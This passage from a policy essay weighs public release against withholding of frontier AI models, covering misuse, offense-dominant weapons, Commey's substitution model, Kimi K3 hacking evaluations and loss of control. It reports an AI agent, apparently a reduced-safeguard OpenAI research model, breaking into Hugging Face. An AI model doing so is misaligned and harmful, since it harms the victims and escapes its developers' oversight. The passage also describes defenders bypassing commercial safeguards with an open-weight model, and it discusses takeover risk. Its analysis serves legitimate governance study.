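Patel expects companies to release less without such a rule. Preparing a public release takes staff away from building the next model, and each release might provoke a backlash if it threatens more jobs. A company also loses less by keeping its best model from outside customers as it comes to depend on them less. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimated that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

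The comparison between public use and self-improvement is weaker when a company keeps a model from the public because it fears malicious users, since it can vet its own researchers far more easily than millions of strangers. A model that faithfully follows instructions could be dangerous in public but fairly safe in a well-run laboratory. Patel's argument is much stronger when the company fears the model itself, because then trustworthy staff are not enough. It is also stronger for someone worried about coups, who has less reason to trust the people running the laboratory.

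AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that 90 days without trouble would show that a model was safe for self-improvement. Members of the public would mostly ask it to do ordinary work and couldn't put it in charge of training its successor, the role in which Patel thinks it would be most dangerous. If the public version also refused to do AI research, the public would learn even less about how the model behaves when doing that research.

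That exception would also preserve some of the company's advantage, because the public would get Fable while the company would still be the only one using Mythos to its full extent. Davidson and colleagues would accept a restriction on AI research but would give auditors access too, which would strengthen Patel's rule.

The rule might also lead a company in a hurry to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because the 90 days would start on the day of release. Another problem is that a developer in a country without the rule wouldn't have to wait at all. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait is a quarter to half of that lead, although a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

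Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research. Only a small group would then know enough to notice if something went wrong, and its leaders would gain enormous power over everyone else. Outside scientists might have spotted mistakes that the insiders missed or had reasons to ignore.

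Kokotajlo's remedy of more public information and scientific study would work even for a model too dangerous to release, whereas Patel's rule requires a public version. Knowing that a secret model exists would at least let the legislature facing a power-hungry president demand access to it.

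## Proliferation and misuse: when wider access does more harm than good

A powerful model could help a legislature resist a president who wants to stay in power, but if everyone had the model, it would also help people who want to kill as many others as possible. When both sides have good strategic advice, each can counter the other's plans, but having the same weapon as an attacker isn't always a defence. If a terrorist group can make a deadly virus, other people are no safer for being able to make one too.

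### When attack is cheaper than defence

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes a strong form of this objection. A weapon is offense-dominant if defending against it is impossible or costs far more than using it. The post predicts that advanced AI will make some such weapons cheap, and that the cost of training such AI will keep falling. Defenders would then have to prepare for every kind of attack, because attackers could choose whichever one had been neglected. Starting two pandemics at once, for example, would be much cheaper than preparing for several.

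Deterrence wouldn't help much either, so equal access would create many potential mass attackers rather than a balance of power. Deterrence has worked for nuclear weapons partly because few states have them, but among thousands of holders, some would be terrorists or irrational. If 1,000 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be about 63%.

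*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why attackers would have the advantage in two areas. In biology, a pathogen copies itself and spreads while scientists are still working on a treatment. In power grids and water systems, operators may leave known software flaws unpatched for years or even decades, because they can't shut the system down or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Developers of frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can fix flaws sooner, so better hacking tools might make browsers safer but water systems more vulnerable.

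There is more evidence of AI misuse in hacking than in biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice could make such a weapon.

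The forum post concludes that some central authority has to get the most powerful AI first and stop everyone else from building anything comparable. It predicts that this authority will be the US and Chinese governments, and accepts that everyone else would be at their mercy. But it argues that AI would make goods so cheap that a few altruistic rulers could give everybody a very good life with a tiny fraction of their resources.

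This seems much too optimistic about rulers. One commenter replied that many people want power over others more than they want to help them. The commenter argued that cheap offensive weapons are good because ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. But a peasant could aim a gun at the knight, while a pandemic would kill other peasants too, so it would be a poor way to hold a government accountable.

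### Non-proliferation without a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, but they don't think one country should control it. They suggest that governments track advanced AI chips, developers protect model weights from theft, and companies screen their users. A virologist could still get help with dangerous pathogens after an identity check. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

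They reject a single state-led project because they think rival states would sabotage it. If the US seemed close to AI that could dominate the world, China could corrupt the training run, hack the data centre's cooling system or, in the worst case, bomb the data centre. They also doubt that American companies could keep their models secret from another superpower. Security strong enough to do so could take years to achieve and would drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers. They aim only for security that would stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

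This is compatible with giving dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have states in mind. The threat of Chinese sabotage might stop an American president from using AI to dominate China, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the president from using the same AI against Congress.

Hendrycks and colleagues see non-proliferation as a temporary measure that would give governments time to make infrastructure harder to attack and stockpile protective equipment. In a discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar agreed that some concentration of power is probably necessary, possibly a lot, but was unsure how much. Hadshar also raised the alternative of distributing power while building up society's defences. Hadshar thinks this would fail if some people had much better AI than others, but that people might be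 able to build well-defended enclaves if capabilities were fairly even.

Hadshar's critic answered that defences take time to install and that nobody can undo a release, so a few governments would have to hold the strongest AI for at least a while. The critic would put more effort into sharing political control over those systems, perhaps by having Congress vote on their priorities. Both positions depend on a legislature that can find out what the systems are doing and overrule the president, so they are much closer than they first appear.

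### Who has to wait

Withholding an AI model from the public does little good if the most dangerous people can get something equivalent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem, based on how quickly each group can find another AI model that provides the withheld capability. A spy agency might steal one or use a foreign release, while a small organisation trying to protect its computers might have to wait.

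Suppose that a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If the capability's usefulness to the group is q, immediate release adds this much to its expected capability at time t:

q·e<sup>−λt</sup>

The table uses Commey's baseline rates, with q = 1 and t = one year. Opportunists are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

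| Group | Rate of finding substitutes (λ) | Average wait | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 per year | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 per year | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | About 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

Release helps opportunists most here. It helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, but this difference is sensitive to the assumptions. In the baseline, Commey assumes the capability is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), which changes the figures to 0.43 and 0.47. If defenders found substitutes much faster than adversaries, release would help the adversaries more.

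The zero rate for opportunists may be too low if the substitute is a public model. If a comparable open-weight model came out after six months on average, and everyone could use it, every group's rate would be at least 2 a year. Release would then add at most 0.14 to anyone's expected capability after a year. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which makes a six-month average plausible, but Commey warns that a particular group's wait may differ from the lag between releases. For example, Moonshot recommends running its open-weight Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which most opportunists don't have.

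Restrictions on AI models can get in defenders' way. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, they first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. They finished the work by running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own systems. This incident doesn't show how often defenders have the same problem, and a hosted service could give vetted defenders a less restricted version. But a defender may not have time to apply for special access during an attack.

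### When release is better than control

Commey also calculates how quickly sophisticated adversaries would have to find substitutes for open release to be better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the threshold is:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which determines how much less future harms and benefits count than present ones. Commey's θ is how much worse release would be than control if these adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do if they had the capability from the start.

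At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, a θ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, they would have to find one within about four months. If θ is 1 or more, release is never better, however quickly they would find one, because the harm from opportunists and the permanent costs of release are at least as large as its benefits. If θ is zero or less, the benefits justify release even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

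A defender-first release might avoid having to choose between the two, but only if defenders use their time well. They have to put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish this work at a rate of μ per year and the private window lasts τ years, their chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and that adversaries take about 13 months to get another model (λ = 0.95). A three-month window then works about 42% of the time and a one-year window about 70%, but no window, however long, would work more than about 72% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year window would work 11% of the time. A longer head start helps slow defenders very little if attackers can get another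 model in the meantime. This is especially worrying because Anthropic warns that defending the world's computer systems might take years.

### What the model recommends

The full model scores four policies by adding up their benefits and subtracting the harm from misuse and any permanent losses. The least negative score is best. Commey also reran the comparison at 2,048 settings, varying 13 inputs such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and how quickly substitutes are found.

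| Policy | Baseline score | Share of settings where it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best defender-first window at baseline lasts 1.72 years. Commey doesn't recommend that length, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. The advantage over immediate release with safeguards is also small.

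Commey chose illustrative inputs instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities that each policy is right. The results depend heavily on the input ranges. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share also rises from 2.5% in the quarter of settings with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. So someone who expects many opportunists to do serious damage can accept Commey's reasoning and still oppose open weights.

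The model barely covers coups. It includes political capture only as part of a one-time loss from controlled access, together with security breaches at the provider and service failures. This loss is zero at baseline. Controlled access's share of wins is 25.8% in the quarter of settings where the loss is lowest and 12.7% in the quarter where it is highest. Someone who thinks exclusive access could lead to a permanent dictatorship might put the loss far above Commey's range.

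The model also uses one category, controlled access, for both a company that controls access alone and one that must serve auditors, opposition parties and several government bodies. This difference matters a great deal for preventing a coup, so the model is more useful for deciding whether to release an AI system to the public than for deciding how many trusted parties should have it.

### Releases that nobody can undo

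Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so a company that is unsure how dangerous its model is has good reason to wait. But a ruler who gains power while everyone waits may also be impossible to remove, so irreversibility is a reason against waiting too.

Skilled users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter people who lack the skill or patience to do so. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that retraining can also weaken the safeguards of hosted models if the company lets customers customise the models. The company can still monitor those customers, though. Gomes is more worried that people will turn to smuggled chips or unmonitored foreign services if governments restrict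 open models without offering a supervised alternative.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks while preserving the model's general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

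The earlier Kimi K3 had seemed less dangerous. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest leading models. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reported that K3 failed all 41 attempts to run its own code through flaws in the engine that Chrome uses for web programs, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. However, K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

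Even without the hacking material, K3.1 Pro was much better than K3 at exploiting real software flaws. It solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, up from 33.3% for K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training across hundreds of areas. Much of its hacking ability probably came from getting better at coding in general.

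Still, the restriction may have made a marginal difference. DeepSeek's rival open model, which attackers could already download, scored 85.7%. Moonshot's release scored lower than that, while the unrestricted version would have scored higher. But someone with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in. Removing dangerous material might work better in biology, if the model needs specialised knowledge that it wouldn't pick up while learning other useful skills.

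### Losing control of the AI

Even developers who don't want to hurt anyone could lose control of their AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single person could cause a disaster by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. They also worry that states would take large risks to automate AI research before their rivals. The Hugging Face incident was a much smaller example of lost control. OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards.

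More developers could make this worse by adding to the race and giving thieves more targets. One critic of Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single Western AI project argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest one. More people would also know the secrets, which would mean more potential spies and leakers.

The critic also questioned how Hadshar and Davidson weighed the risks. They doubted that AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons was dangerous enough to outweigh the risk from concentrated power. But they acknowledged that they hadn't modelled the comparison, and that their estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI, under 10%, was lower than many other people's. The critic thought either danger could turn out to be larger, and that people could wait a few more years for access because most capabilities would spread eventually.

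The authors replied that they worried less about people missing a few years of benefits than about a huge imbalance of power between those with AI and those without it, which could have lasting effects. The critic said the risk of totalitarianism mattered far more than unequal access. The authors answered that even a short period of extreme inequality in power would make totalitarianism significantly more likely.

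This is a good reply to the suggestion that people can simply wait, but it doesn't settle which risk is larger.

Even people who worry more about AI takeover than about dictatorship don't have to oppose every form of sharing. Letting auditors and legislators use a model on its developer's servers doesn't create another developer or another copy of the weights to steal. They have a much stronger case against publishing the weights or making the leading company sell them to competitors, because either would help more companies join the race.
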